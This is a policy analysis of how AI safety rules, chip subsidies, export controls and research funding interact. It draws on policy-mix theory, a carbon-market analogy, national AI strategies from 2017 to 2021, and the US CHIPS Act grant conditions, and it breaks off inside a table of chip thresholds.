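# How AI safety rules, chip subsidies, export controls and research funding affect one another

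## The four kinds of instrument and the theory of policy mixes

Governments steer artificial intelligence mainly with four kinds of policy instrument. They subsidise the computing power on which AI models run, regulate models and their makers for safety, restrict the export of advanced chips, and fund research. The United States, the European Union, China and Britain each use some version of these tools, usually through different departments and under different laws. The tools tend to affect the same few firms. A company with a public grant for a chip factory may need a licence to sell the factory's chips abroad. A model that a start-up trained in a publicly funded computing centre may fall under safety rules because of how much computing was used to train it.

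Political scientists call the set of instruments that act on one field at the same time an instrument mix. A policy mix also includes the strategy behind the instruments and the processes by which governments make and apply them. Most of what political scientists know about such mixes comes from energy, climate and innovation policy. Some researchers have begun to apply these terms to AI, including Chirita et al. in a study of how governments frame the technology.

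### The instruments and who controls them

A compute subsidy lowers what a firm or university pays for computing power ("compute"). In China, Beijing covers up to 30% of compute costs and Shenzhen up to 50%, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Governments can also spend the money further up the supply chain, on the data centres that house chips or the factories that make them. Almost any level of government can provide these subsidies. In the United States, Congress approves federal grants and tax credits, and many states add tax breaks for data centres. In the EU, national governments hold most of the money, the European Commission checks that their subsidies do not distort the single market, and the EU budget helps pay for a few shared projects, including the planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres.

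Safety regulation puts duties on those who develop or use AI. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, applies directly in every member state. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The act identifies these models mainly by a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. National authorities enforce the act for most other uses of AI. In the United States, both the states and Congress can regulate AI. California passed a law on the most advanced models in 2025, and Congress could displace it with a federal law, which is called preemption.

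An export control forbids the sale of certain goods abroad without a licence. A US company that wants to ship one of the most powerful AI chips to a customer in China has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS decides whether the sale needs a licence largely from a measure of the chip's computing power. In the US, only the federal government can impose export controls. In the EU, a common regulation lists the sensitive goods and national authorities grant the licences, so the Dutch government decides on exports of Dutch chip-making machines.

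Research funding is the oldest of the four. A typical example is a US National Science Foundation grant to a university group that studies how to make models more reliable. Federal agencies are the main public funders in the United States, as UK Research and Innovation is in Britain. The EU runs its own research programme alongside the national ones. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey of policymakers, describes many of the member states' own measures for data, infrastructure, research, firm support and skills, under a plan that the EU is supposed to coordinate.

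Different levels of government hold the four powers, and the division varies by jurisdiction. National governments license exports, even inside the EU. Safety law is made largely at the European level in the EU and partly by the states in America, while subsidies come from every level of government. Official descriptions of AI policy can obscure this division. *The European approach to artificial intelligence policymaking* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026) groups the EU's instruments under regulation, capability-building and adoption. Compute subsidies and research money fit that scheme, but it has no obvious place for export controls, which are meant to stop someone from obtaining a technology.

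### From one tool per target to a mixture of tools

The theory of policy mixes starts with the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who argued in 1952 that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

An invented example shows why. A government wants 20 more units of computing power at home and no more going to a rival country. Its only instrument is a subsidy for chip production. Each unit of subsidy adds 2 units of computing power at home and, because some of the extra chips go abroad, 1 unit in the rival country. Ten units of subsidy meet the target at home but miss the target abroad by 10, and no amount of subsidy can meet both. The government then adds a licence rule, and each unit of strictness keeps 1 unit of computing power from the rival without changing anything at home. Ten units of subsidy and ten of strictness meet both targets.

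The instruments must be independent. If the government had instead added a tax credit that gives 4 units at home and 2 to the rival, it would have had two instruments but still no solution, because the credit moves both quantities in the same proportion as the subsidy. Twenty units at home would still mean ten for the rival. In algebraic terms, the targets are equations and the instruments are unknowns, and extra unknowns help only if their effects are not multiples of one another.

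Side effects change how much of each instrument the government needs. Suppose the licence rule also reduces chip makers' foreign sales, so that they build half a unit less at home for each unit of strictness. The government can still reach both targets, but it now needs about 13.3 units of each instrument, a third more subsidy than before.

Economists still apply this logic in reverse, expecting an extra tool to add little when another tool already reaches its target. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) reports a model economy in which emissions are the main thing to correct, and measures each policy's benefit as the rise in household consumption that would be worth the same. A subsidy for renewable energy alone is worth 1.11%, a tax on fossil inputs alone 1.31% and a carbon price alone about 1.71%. Adding the subsidy to the carbon price gives 1.7092% and adding the tax gives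 1.7159%, so neither adds much. This result comes from one model with one dominant failure. A government that also wanted, say, a domestic wind industry would have a second target and a reason for a second tool.

Tinbergen saw no guarantee that targets and instruments would be equal in number, and he expected complicated systems of economic policy to consist almost always of mixtures, as Howlett and Rayner (2013) point out in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation*. They complain that later writers still forced complex situations into the simple case of equal numbers. *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* (del Rio and Howlett, 2013) goes further, arguing that the rule is of little use outside the simplest circumstances.

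Its main weakness for this subject is the assumption, made in the invented case above, that a unit of subsidy adds 2 units of computing power at home whether or not the licence rule exists. When instruments interact, one changes what another can do. The economist Robert Mundell gave the classic example in 1962, in the work that introduced the phrase "policy mix". He found that with a floating exchange rate, monetary policy is a powerful way to stabilise an economy and fiscal policy is powerless, while with a fixed exchange rate the reverse is true. A third policy, the exchange-rate regime, therefore determines which of the two works.

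The phrase "policy mix" stayed mostly within economics until about 1990. It then spread to environmental policy and, in the early 2000s, to research and innovation policy, where EU expert groups adopted it while looking for ways to raise research spending to 3% of GDP. Governments still use it. Uyarra's *Policy Mix para la Estrategia Nacional de CTCI 2026*, for example, explains the concept for the update of Chile's national innovation strategy.

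### Many policymakers, many levels

*Reconceptualising the 'policy mix' for innovation* (Flanagan, Uyarra and Laranja, 2011) criticises innovation experts for discussing "balanced" or "appropriate" mixes as if a single, neutral policymaker outside the government chose the instruments. Real states contain many departments, agencies and levels with their own aims. An organisation targeted by a policy can also lobby for an instrument, receive money under it and help to carry it out. The AI industry has many such organisations. A chip maker, for example, may lobby for a subsidy, collect it, and then screen its own customers under the export rules.

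Flanagan and colleagues trace the tensions in a policy mix to conflicts between rationales (why a government thinks it should act), between goals, and between ways of implementing a policy. Implementation gets less attention than it deserves. They compare nine "innovation voucher" schemes in eight EU countries, which let small firms buy research from universities and similar bodies. A voucher was worth 500 euros in Wallonia and up to 25,000 in Portugal, and the rules on who could receive one and whom they could buy from also varied. The way a voucher interacts with a research grant would therefore differ from place to place. Policies grouped together as "compute subsidies" or "safety rules" may also differ in ways that change how they interact with other policies.

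Their study of the North West of England also found that regional innovation policy mattered less than national decisions on defence, health, energy and security, many of them made long before. The policies that most affect a field may therefore come from outside it, so an analysis of AI policy that looked only at measures with "AI" in the title would miss a good part of the mix.

Flanagan and colleagues are doubtful about coordination, the usual remedy. They argue that each new coordinating body adds actors and interests that must themselves be coordinated. They cite the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held in the 1950s that agencies with different goals can only adjust to one another as they go along. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much coordination costs or achieves. They also concede that particular interactions will often be hard to detect, which is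 still true.

del Rio and Howlett turn the same observation into a classification. They ask whether a mix has one goal or several, one policy field or several, and one government or several, which gives eight types. Tinbergen's simple case is at one end. At the other is the mix with many goals, many fields and many governments, and AI policy belongs there on all three counts. They also separate horizontal conflicts, between instruments at the same level of government, from vertical ones, between levels. Officials can often ease a horizontal conflict by technical means, for instance by choosing a different instrument or changing its design. Vertical conflicts resist this, because an EU institution and a member state, or Washington and a US state, may want different things, and then the matter comes down to bargaining.

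### How mixes grow

Governments rarely design a mix from scratch. Howlett and Rayner borrow from the study of institutions a set of terms for what happens instead.

In layering, the most common pattern, a government adds new instruments and leaves the old ones in place. Layering meets little political resistance, since the people who benefit from an existing instrument have no reason to fight an addition that does not affect it. It also tends to accumulate goals that do not fit together and tools that work against one another. In drift, a government keeps its instruments the same while circumstances change, so their effects change too. Drift is sometimes deliberate, because opponents too weak to repeal a policy may still be able to block the updates it needs. In conversion, a government uses old instruments for new goals. In replacement, it discards the old mix and starts again. Replacement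 gives designers the most freedom but seldom happens.

All of these apply to AI. Export-control law, for example, is much older than AI chips, so using it to restrict them is a kind of conversion. Drift can happen without anyone intending it because the technology changes so fast. A threshold that covered a handful of machines or models in one year may cover dozens a few years later, even if the rule stays the same. Falling costs can affect subsidies in a similar way. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, compute subsidies and measures to increase price competition help consumers only under certain cost conditions, and as computing gets cheaper, the case for subsidies grows stronger while competition measures may stop working.

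Migone and Howlett (2024), in *The purpose of policy portfolios*, argue that a good initial design does not protect a policy against layering for long. Even a superbly crafted policy can degenerate through successive additions, and much of the daily work of policy consists of holding ill-fitting parts together. Howlett and Rayner are a little more hopeful. They compare the task to that of software engineers who patch a system they cannot rewrite, and think governments can patch deliberately and with some skill. Flanagan and colleagues warn that tools that complement each other in theory may begin to interfere once enough of them are layered together. They also observe that people learn, so a repeated instrument may have a different effect the third time than it did the first. British universities, for example, came to game the Research Assessment Exercise, a repeated official grading of their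 research.

### Consistency, coherence, credibility and comprehensiveness

By the 2010s the literature had many terms for a good policy mix and little agreement on what they meant. Karoline Rogge and Kristin Reichardt, who worked on the German shift to renewable energy, tried to settle the terms in a working paper, *Going Beyond Instrument Interactions* (2015), which was published in *Research Policy* as *Policy mixes for sustainability transitions* (2016). The three building blocks of their scheme are the elements of a mix (the strategy and the instruments), the processes that make and apply them, and the characteristics that describe how good the whole mix is. A 2019 paper by Kern, Rogge and Howlett, also titled *Policy mixes for sustainability transitions*, describes a general move in the same direction, from lists of instruments towards goals, strategies and processes.

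**Consistency** is how well the elements fit together at a given time. They are weakly consistent if they do not contradict one another, and strongly consistent if they support one another, so that together they achieve more than they would separately. Rogge and Reichardt assess consistency at three levels.

- Within the strategy, a government should be able to reach its objectives together without serious trade-offs, and its plans should match the objectives. Their examples are climate targets that may or may not sit well with energy security or competitiveness, and interim targets that may or may not lead to the long-term ones. In AI the obvious candidate for trouble is a state that wants its chip makers to win the world market and also wants to deny some of that market the best chips.
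- Within the instrument mix, the test is interaction. Positive interactions mean strong consistency, neutral ones weak consistency, and negative ones inconsistency.
- Between the instrument mix and the strategy, the question is whether the tools, taken together, can reach the stated goals. A strategy that promises safe AI and comes with no body to check safety fails at this level even if nothing in it contradicts anything else.

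The levels depend on each other. Conflicting goals are a major source of friction between instruments, so adjusting the instruments may do little if the underlying disagreement is about the goals.

**Coherence** is a property of policymaking processes, which are coherent when departments and levels of government work together systematically towards the objectives. Rogge and Reichardt cite the recurring disputes over jurisdiction between Germany's environment and economics ministries, which may have slowed the energy transition, and contrast them with the joint energy and climate departments of Britain and Denmark. They expect coherent processes to produce more consistent mixes, but present this as a presumption. Exceptions are easy to imagine, since a badly coordinated government can choose compatible instruments by chance, and a well-coordinated one can agree on instruments that conflict.

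Howlett and Rayner use the same words differently: consistency concerns the tools, coherence the goals, and congruence the fit between goals and tools. A reader who moves between the two schools can easily mistake a statement about a state's goals for one about its ministries. This report uses Rogge and Reichardt's meanings from here on.

**Credibility** is the extent to which people find a policy mix believable and reliable. It matters most for decisions that take years to produce returns, such as building a chip factory or starting a research career. Rogge and Reichardt point to an analysis of *Photon*, a German solar-industry magazine, from 1996 to 2012. Stable policy and support from political leaders seemed to matter most for credibility, followed by the fit between instruments and the level of the subsidy. One trade magazine in one country is weak evidence for a general ranking, but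 it suggests that a generous subsidy that keeps changing may attract less investment than its budget implies.

A policy mix is **comprehensive** if it has a strategy, at least one instrument to carry it out, and instruments that together address all the failures holding the field back. Rogge and Reichardt sort instruments by purpose into those that push a technology forward from the supply side, such as research grants; those that pull it along by creating demand; and those that work on the system as a whole, such as market rules and infrastructure. They built this table to promote clean technology, so it covers instruments that encourage or discourage use. Export controls fit awkwardly here too. They resemble an ordinary product ban, except that the product stays legal at home and the ban depends on who the buyer is.

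### A worked example from the carbon market

Climate policy is the clearest example of one instrument cancelling another. Suppose a country's power stations and factories would emit 110 units of carbon dioxide without restrictions. The government issues permits for 100 units, requires every emitter to hold permits for what it emits, and lets firms trade them. Together, firms must then avoid 10 units. If the first unit costs 5 euros to avoid, the second 10, and so on up to 50 for the tenth, the price of a permit settles at about 50 euros, because any firm that can avoid a unit for less will do so and sell the permit.

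The government now subsidises wind power, which replaces enough coal to cut emissions by 6 units. Without permits, emissions would be 104, so firms have to avoid only 4 more units. The permit price falls to about 20 euros. A steelworks that would have cleaned up its furnace at a price of 50 now buys permits instead. Total emissions are still 100, so the subsidy has changed only who emits and at what price. If the government wants the subsidy to lower total emissions by 6 units, it has to tighten the cap to 94. Firms then have to avoid 10 units beyond the 6 that the wind farms cut, and the price goes back to 50.

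Under a carbon tax of 50 euros, firms would still avoid their 10 units because the tax does not fall when wind farms open. The wind farms would cut 6 more, bringing the total down to 94. The same subsidy therefore cuts emissions by 6 units when combined with a tax, but does not reduce them under a fixed cap.

Economists call the cancelling a waterbed effect, since a mattress of water pushed down in one place rises in another. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, put it in a formula for a market that covers several countries:

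Δe\* = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × Δe

Here Δe is the cut that a policy makes in the country that adopts it, at a given permit price, and Δe\* is the change in total emissions once the price has adjusted. W is the share of the cut that the waterbed effect cancels, which is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a tax. L is leakage, the share of the cut that other countries in the same market offset directly, for example when a country closes coal plants and imports coal power from its neighbour. If L is 0, the 6-unit cut from wind doesn't change total emissions when W is 1, and lowers them by 3 units when W is a half. If L is greater than 1, a policy that cuts emissions at home can raise them overall.

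Real carbon markets lie between the extremes. The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covers about 35 to 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026). In 2015 the EU adopted a reserve that takes in permits when more than 833 million are in circulation and releases them when there are fewer than 400 million. Since a 2018 reform, the system also cancels some permits permanently. A wind subsidy that leaves permits unused can therefore send more of them into the reserve and automatically tighten the cap a little. Perino and colleagues say that the reserve has "punctured" the waterbed, and conclude that support for renewables can now bring real reductions across the system. They are much more critical of measures that restrict production in one country. Britain added £18 a tonne to its power stations'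 carbon costs from 2013 to 2020 and cut domestic emissions sharply, but such policies always leak to some extent, and some backfire.

No AI instrument fixes a total in this way, so the example applies only by analogy. A subsidy budget limits spending, a licence rule attaches a condition to each sale, and a training-compute threshold determines which models carry extra duties without limiting their number. The closest thing to a cap was the country limits on chip imports in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. If those limits had taken effect, a compute subsidy in a capped country might mostly have changed which firms got the permitted chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies the idea of a tradable limit to AI and links it to efficiency and sustainability, but it remains a proposal.

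A looser resemblance to the carbon market may matter more in practice. When chip makers cannot expand output quickly, limited supply acts for a while like a cap, so a subsidy in one country draws chips away from buyers in another and raises the price for everyone. Unlike a legal cap, this limit weakens as new factories open. The general lesson from the carbon market is to check what adjusts when a new instrument is introduced, such as a price, a quantity or a firm's choice of where to build, and how much of the intended effect that adjustment offsets.

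### Questions to ask of any two instruments

Flanagan and colleagues note that instruments can interact across policy fields, levels of government, places and points in time. Two instruments may affect the same actor, different actors in the same process, or processes that seem unrelated but turn out to be linked. This account and Rogge and Reichardt's scheme together suggest five questions to ask about any pair of AI policies.

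Analyzing a policy mix involves identifying the goals each instrument serves and the actors it reaches. An instrument's official purpose is only a start, since a measure that a government justifies by security may also protect an industry. Two instruments that apply to the same company will almost certainly affect each other. One that applies to a chip maker and one that applies to a university may do so too, through the price of chips.

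*By what channel do they meet?* Five channels cover most of what happens in AI policy.

| Channel | How one instrument reaches the other | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It changes the funds or costs on which the other depends | Lost export sales leave a subsidised chip maker with less to invest |
| Eligibility | Its rules decide who may benefit from the other | A grant programme shuts out firms that expand in certain countries |
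| Shared threshold | Both take effect at the same measured number, or at related ones | A safety law and a reporting rule both count training operations |
| Jurisdiction | It decides whether the other applies at all | A federal law displaces a state law |
| Expectations | It changes what people believe about the other's future | Firms put off safety work because they expect a postponement |

If the same level of government controls both instruments, an order or an amendment may be enough to reconcile them. If different levels control them, someone has to negotiate or go to court.

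Del Rio and Howlett offer a scale for the direction and strength of the interaction between two instruments. What each would achieve alone counts as 1. If the two together achieve more than 2, there is synergy, and at exactly 2 they are fully complementary. Between 1 and 2 there is a weak conflict, because the second instrument still adds something, but less than it would alone. Below 1 the conflict is strong, because the pair achieves less than either would alone. In the carbon example, the wind subsidy would cut 6 units alone but adds nothing to a cap that would cut 10 alone. The scale fits this example only roughly, because the two instruments have unequal effects.

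A hypothetical example shows how these questions fit together. A city pays half of the compute costs of local AI start-ups, and a national law requires safety tests for any model above a certain training-compute threshold. The goals, growth and safety, need not conflict. Both measures affect the same start-ups, or at least the ambitious ones. The subsidy leads some firms to train larger models and so cross the threshold, and the tests then use up some of the money they saved. The measures come from different levels of government, and the city cannot change the law. The direction of the interaction is not obvious. The subsidy may bring more models under the safety rules, which the national regulator would welcome, while the rules make the subsidy worth less to the city. Or firms may stop just short of the threshold, in which case the law changes how they use the subsidy without leading to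 any tests. One instrument can therefore strengthen another that weakens it in return, and a single score for the pair would not show both effects.

The example also shows why evidence on AI policy is hard to get. Placing a pair of instruments on the scale requires knowing what each would have achieved alone, and governments almost never introduce them one at a time under conditions that allow a comparison. Researchers can usually trace how one instrument affects another, for example by reading in a law that a grant excludes certain firms, or by seeing in a company's accounts that a licence rule reduced its sales. This evidence shows that the two instruments interacted, and often the direction of the effect, but seldom its size.

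We should not expect a government to remove every conflict among its policies. Rogge and Reichardt warn that complete consistency and coherence may be impossible because past decisions lock governments in, established interests resist change, responsibilities are scattered, and some aims conflict. They add that consistency and coherence are worth having only so far as they make policy more effective or less costly. A government may reasonably accept some conflict between its chip sales and its security rules if it wants both and can have neither in full.

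## 2017 to 2021: national AI strategies with many goals and few links between them

Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*). Governments typically promised growth, scientific leadership, better public services and ethical AI, and relied mainly on research funding to achieve these goals. In Rogge and Reichardt's terms, most of these strategies were weakly consistent at best. Their goals did not openly contradict one another, but few governments explained how one policy tool would help or hinder another.

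### China's plan of 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set goals for industry and for rules, with the same three target dates for both. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, produced the English version, *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
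|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The industry goals are numerical targets, while the goals for rules, and most of the tools behind them, are much vaguer. To promote AI, the State Council planned a major state research programme, more support from existing science funds, tax breaks for small firms and start-ups, and more supercomputing centres. On ethics and law it mostly ordered research, for instance into who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Self-driving cars and service robots were an exception. The State Council wanted safety laws for them quickly, to give the technology a legal foundation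 that would help it spread faster. The EU later put a similar link between regulation and growth at the centre of its policy.

Elsewhere the plan calls for "the coordination of encouraging development and reasonable regulation" but gives no method for settling conflicts between them. The office in charge of carrying it out was part of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which mainly promotes research.

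Two of the plan's other aims were harder to reconcile. The State Council admitted that China lagged in high-end chips, and it encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies abroad and foreign firms to open research centres in China. It also wanted civilian AI to move quickly into defence, which gave foreign governments a reason to restrict China's access to foreign technology. The United States cited this reason when it limited chip sales to China from 2022.

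China's industry ministry later issued a three-year action plan that supplied some of the missing detail. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several documents that expanded on the State Council's plan, with some concrete metrics. Anyone who read only the 2017 text would therefore underestimate how closely Chinese officials tied goals to policy tools.

### The American initiative of 2019 and 2020

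President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. The order directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data and computing resources to researchers, and train workers, but it provided no new money. It also aimed to open foreign markets to American AI firms while keeping critical AI technology away from rival countries. Those aims can conflict over a single sale, and the order did not rank them.

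The White House, like the EU, argued that AI needed public trust, but it drew a different conclusion about regulation. In November 2020 its budget office put public trust first among ten principles for agencies that regulate AI, but told those agencies to avoid measures that would needlessly hamper innovation. Congress gave the White House's AI initiative a legal basis in a law that took effect in January 2021. The law also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

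In October 2019 the Commerce Department barred unlicensed exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii, for their part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. This was the strictest American measure against AI companies in these years, and it was separate from the initiative.

### "Excellence and trust" in the EU

Under the EU's Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the Commission and the member states aimed for 20 billion euros of public and private investment in AI each year during the 2020s. The Commission itself committed 1.5 billion euros for 2018 to 2020, so most of the money had to come from national governments and firms. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines.

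In February 2020 the Commission moved towards binding rules with a white paper, a policy document for consultation, on "a European approach to excellence and trust". "Excellence" covered research centres, skills and investment. "Trust" covered legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission argued that the second would help the first, in roughly these steps:

1. Citizens and firms hold back from using AI because they cannot tell whether it is safe or fair.
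2. Legal requirements guarantee a minimum standard, so more of them buy it.
3. European developers sell more and invest more.
4. A single European rulebook also spares them from having to satisfy a different law in each member state.

This is an assertion of strong consistency, in which research money increases the supply of AI and regulation increases the demand for it.

In April 2021 the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act together with a revised Coordinated Plan. It estimated that an average high-risk system, worth about 170,000 euros, would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros to bring into line with the rules and perhaps another 3,000 to 7,500 to verify, or 5 to 9% of the price in total. If a developer earns a fifth of the price, 34,000 euros, on each system, the highest estimate would reduce that to 19,500 euros, and the rules would have to raise its sales by about 74% to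 leave its profit unchanged. A developer that sells one design to many customers can spread the cost and needs a much smaller increase. Extra sales could therefore make up for the costs at some firms but not at others. Nobody could check this in 2021 because no comparable law was in force.

The proposal did join the two halves in one way, by providing for "regulatory sandboxes" in which firms could test systems under an authority's supervision, with priority access for small firms. It classified AI systems mainly by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Negotiators later added the training-compute threshold for general-purpose models.

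In October 2020, 14 member states, led by Denmark, published a position paper called *Innovative and Trustworthy AI: Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The title endorsed the Commission's claim, and the governments shared its goals, but they preferred voluntary labels and other soft measures. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of technology regulation, estimated that the act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's own cost study, replied that this estimate greatly overstated how much AI the strict rules would cover.

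Critics who wanted stronger rules feared that the promise of growth would weaken them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, complained in 2019 that industry pressure had removed the "red lines" from the ethics guidelines, and called the result ethics washing. Max von Thun's essay in the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) argues that the wish for European AI champions led some policymakers to actively undermine the AI Act. If he is right, the effect was the opposite of what the Commission claimed, and it came through lobbying and bargaining over the text before any firm had to comply. The dispute reopened when the EU postponed parts of the act in 2025 and 2026.

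### Scoring how well goals match instruments

Several researchers have tried to measure these links. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examined the strategies of 20 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, Germany and India, and scored the connection between each of 12 kinds of goal and each of 10 kinds of instrument from 0 to 3. For example, if a government lists responsible AI as a goal, technical standards score 0 if the strategy never mentions them, 1 if it mentions them without connecting them to the goal, 2 if it implies a connection, and 3 if it explains how the standards will make AI more responsible. Two people coded each document separately and agreed fairly well, with a chance-corrected agreement on the scores of 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

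Economic goals had the firmest backing. Research funding appeared in 95% of the strategies, and 85% explicitly tied it to economic competitiveness. Ethical AI was a goal in 85%, but Azin and Zandhessami found that it lacked policy instruments, or had only vague ones, more often than any other goal. They also report that 68% of strategies linked ethics to regulation. If both shares refer to the same sample, about four in five governments with an ethics goal linked it to regulation, so vague instruments were probably a bigger problem than missing ones. Research funding, training programmes and new institutions tended to appear together, while regulation was only loosely connected to that group. This is the study's best evidence that there were few links between promoting AI and controlling it.

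They also found that countries with better-coordinated governments had better-aligned strategies, with a correlation of 0.67. Differences in coordination would account for about 45% of the differences in alignment. This fits Rogge and Reichardt's presumption that coherent processes produce consistent policy mixes, but a correlation cannot show that coordination caused the alignment. Countries better prepared for AI also scored higher on implementation, so administrative capacity may explain part of both coordination and alignment.

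The exact figures may be unreliable. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample as "15-20" strategies and describe trends up to 2025, but the 20 strategies they list all date from 2017 to 2021. Any share of 20 strategies should be a multiple of 5%, which 68% is not. They also class Germany's approach as "risk-focused" in one place and "rights-based" in another.

The study's ten categories leave out compute subsidies and export controls, two of the four instruments that this report follows. The study therefore could not have picked up the American licence rule of October 2019, whatever that rule's effect on Chinese AI firms. The scores are also based only on the text of the strategies, so a government can earn a 3 with one good paragraph and then spend nothing, and safety research that a ministry funds does not count if its strategy never mentions it.

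### Comparing strategies with one another

Faveri and Bhasin instead study how far governments have made the same choices. Their conference paper, *Regional and National AI Strategies* (2026), uses horizontal "coherence" for similarity between countries and vertical "coherence" for similarity between a region and its members. Their full study uses the term convergence, which is clearer because two countries can have identical strategies even if their ministries don't communicate with each other.

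One review covers 74 national AI strategies from 2017 to 2025, 46 of them from 2021 or earlier, and lists which goals, approaches and principles each contains. Support for research appears in 71 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, national security in 15, and a focus on legislation or regulation in fewer than 30. Most strategies therefore endorsed ethical use without making law a main part of the plan.

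Some of that gap may come from a division of labour. An EU member state can leave much of its AI law to Brussels. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that security may be rare as a goal because governments cover it in separate strategies, such as Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy. Their comparison of the EU with its members treats the Commission's 2025 action plan as the current regional strategy, so a mismatch with a national strategy from 2019 may only show that priorities changed. They find close agreement on economic aims and regulation, and less on diversity and inclusion, which the Commission stresses more than most member states do.

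Similar strategies can conflict. Becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59 of the 74 strategies. Even if each of those governments has a consistent plan, they would still compete for the same researchers, investment and chips. Strategies can also be similar because one was copied from another. African national strategies match the African Union's most closely, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise drew on the regional text.

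### Many goals in one document

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score individual laws and policies, most of them American, on five subjects: safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Their software cuts each text into overlapping 200-word passages, compares them with written descriptions of each subject, and uses the best matches to produce scores from 0 to 100. The 20 documents they had selected as models of safety policy averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security.

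Carvão and colleagues conclude that AI policies usually pursue several goals at once. The strategies of 2017 to 2021 support that, but the scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because cybersecurity counts towards both subjects. The scores also depend on the scorer. Carvão and colleagues' method gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using the same criteria, gave it 100 and 2.5.

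Experts interviewed for the study also warned that a law's effect depends on funding, enforcement and years of implementation, which cannot be judged from its text. The scores do not distinguish rules that promote something from rules that restrict or exempt it. For example, the EU's AI Act scored 53 for national security, although it excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

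## 2022 and 2023: chip subsidies and export controls in the United States

Few of the national strategies of 2017 to 2021 tied one policy tool to another, but in 2022 the United States did so by law. On 9 August President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises domestic chip factories. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. The department runs both policies through its agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) awards the grants, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences.

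Congress limited what companies that receive the grants may do in China, so the subsidy serves some of the same purpose as the export controls. But the controls may weaken the subsidy's effect by reducing American chip companies' sales in China, which fund some of their research.

### What the CHIPS Act paid for

Congress appropriated about 52.7 billion dollars for chips, including 39 billion for building and equipping factories and about 11 billion for research programmes at the Commerce Department. A company that builds a chip plant can also claim a tax credit worth 25% of its investment. The aim was to correct an imbalance in the industry. American firms led the world in chip design, but the country made only about 10% of the world's commercial chips, according to NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the rule that sets the grant conditions.

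Science funding made up most of the act's headline total of 280 billion dollars. But Congress only authorised most of that money, setting a ceiling and leaving the actual spending to each year's budget. For 2024, it had authorised 15.6 billion dollars for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about 9.1 billion. The chip subsidies were therefore much more dependable than the research funding.

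### A subsidy condition that works like an export control

A company that accepts a grant signs an agreement with the Commerce Secretary. For ten years after the award, it may not materially expand chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern". The term covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but for chip makers it mostly means China. NIST turned this into numbers:

- A recipient may not add more than 5% to the capacity of an existing plant by building new cleanroom space or production lines.
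- A plant that makes older "legacy" chips has more room, but an expansion of 10% or more ends its exemption.
- A recipient may expand legacy production beyond that, or build a new legacy plant, only if at least 85% of the output, by value, ends up in products used in the country concerned.
- A recipient that breaks these terms may have to repay the whole award.

A second condition bars recipients from joint research and technology licensing with Chinese entities in sensitive fields. NIST defined those fields partly by the export control list, so a change to that list can also change which research and licensing the condition bars.

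The two instruments differ mainly in that export controls apply to products and technologies, while the grant condition applies to the company that takes the grant. BIS can stop an American machine from reaching a factory in China, but it has less power over a Korean company that builds a new hall there and fills it with Japanese machines. If that company has taken a grant, the condition covers the hall whatever machines are inside. When one commenter asked NIST to limit the research condition to technology already subject to the export rules, NIST refused because recipients may have operations abroad that those rules do not cover.

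The technical limits in the two rules overlap but differ for logic chips, the kind that perform calculations:

| Type of chip | Export rules treat a plant as advanced if it makes | Grant recipients may not expand production of |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre chips or newer, or chips with non-flat transistors | Anything newer than the 28-nanometre generation |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | The same |
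| NAND (storage memory) | Chips with 128 layers or more | The same |

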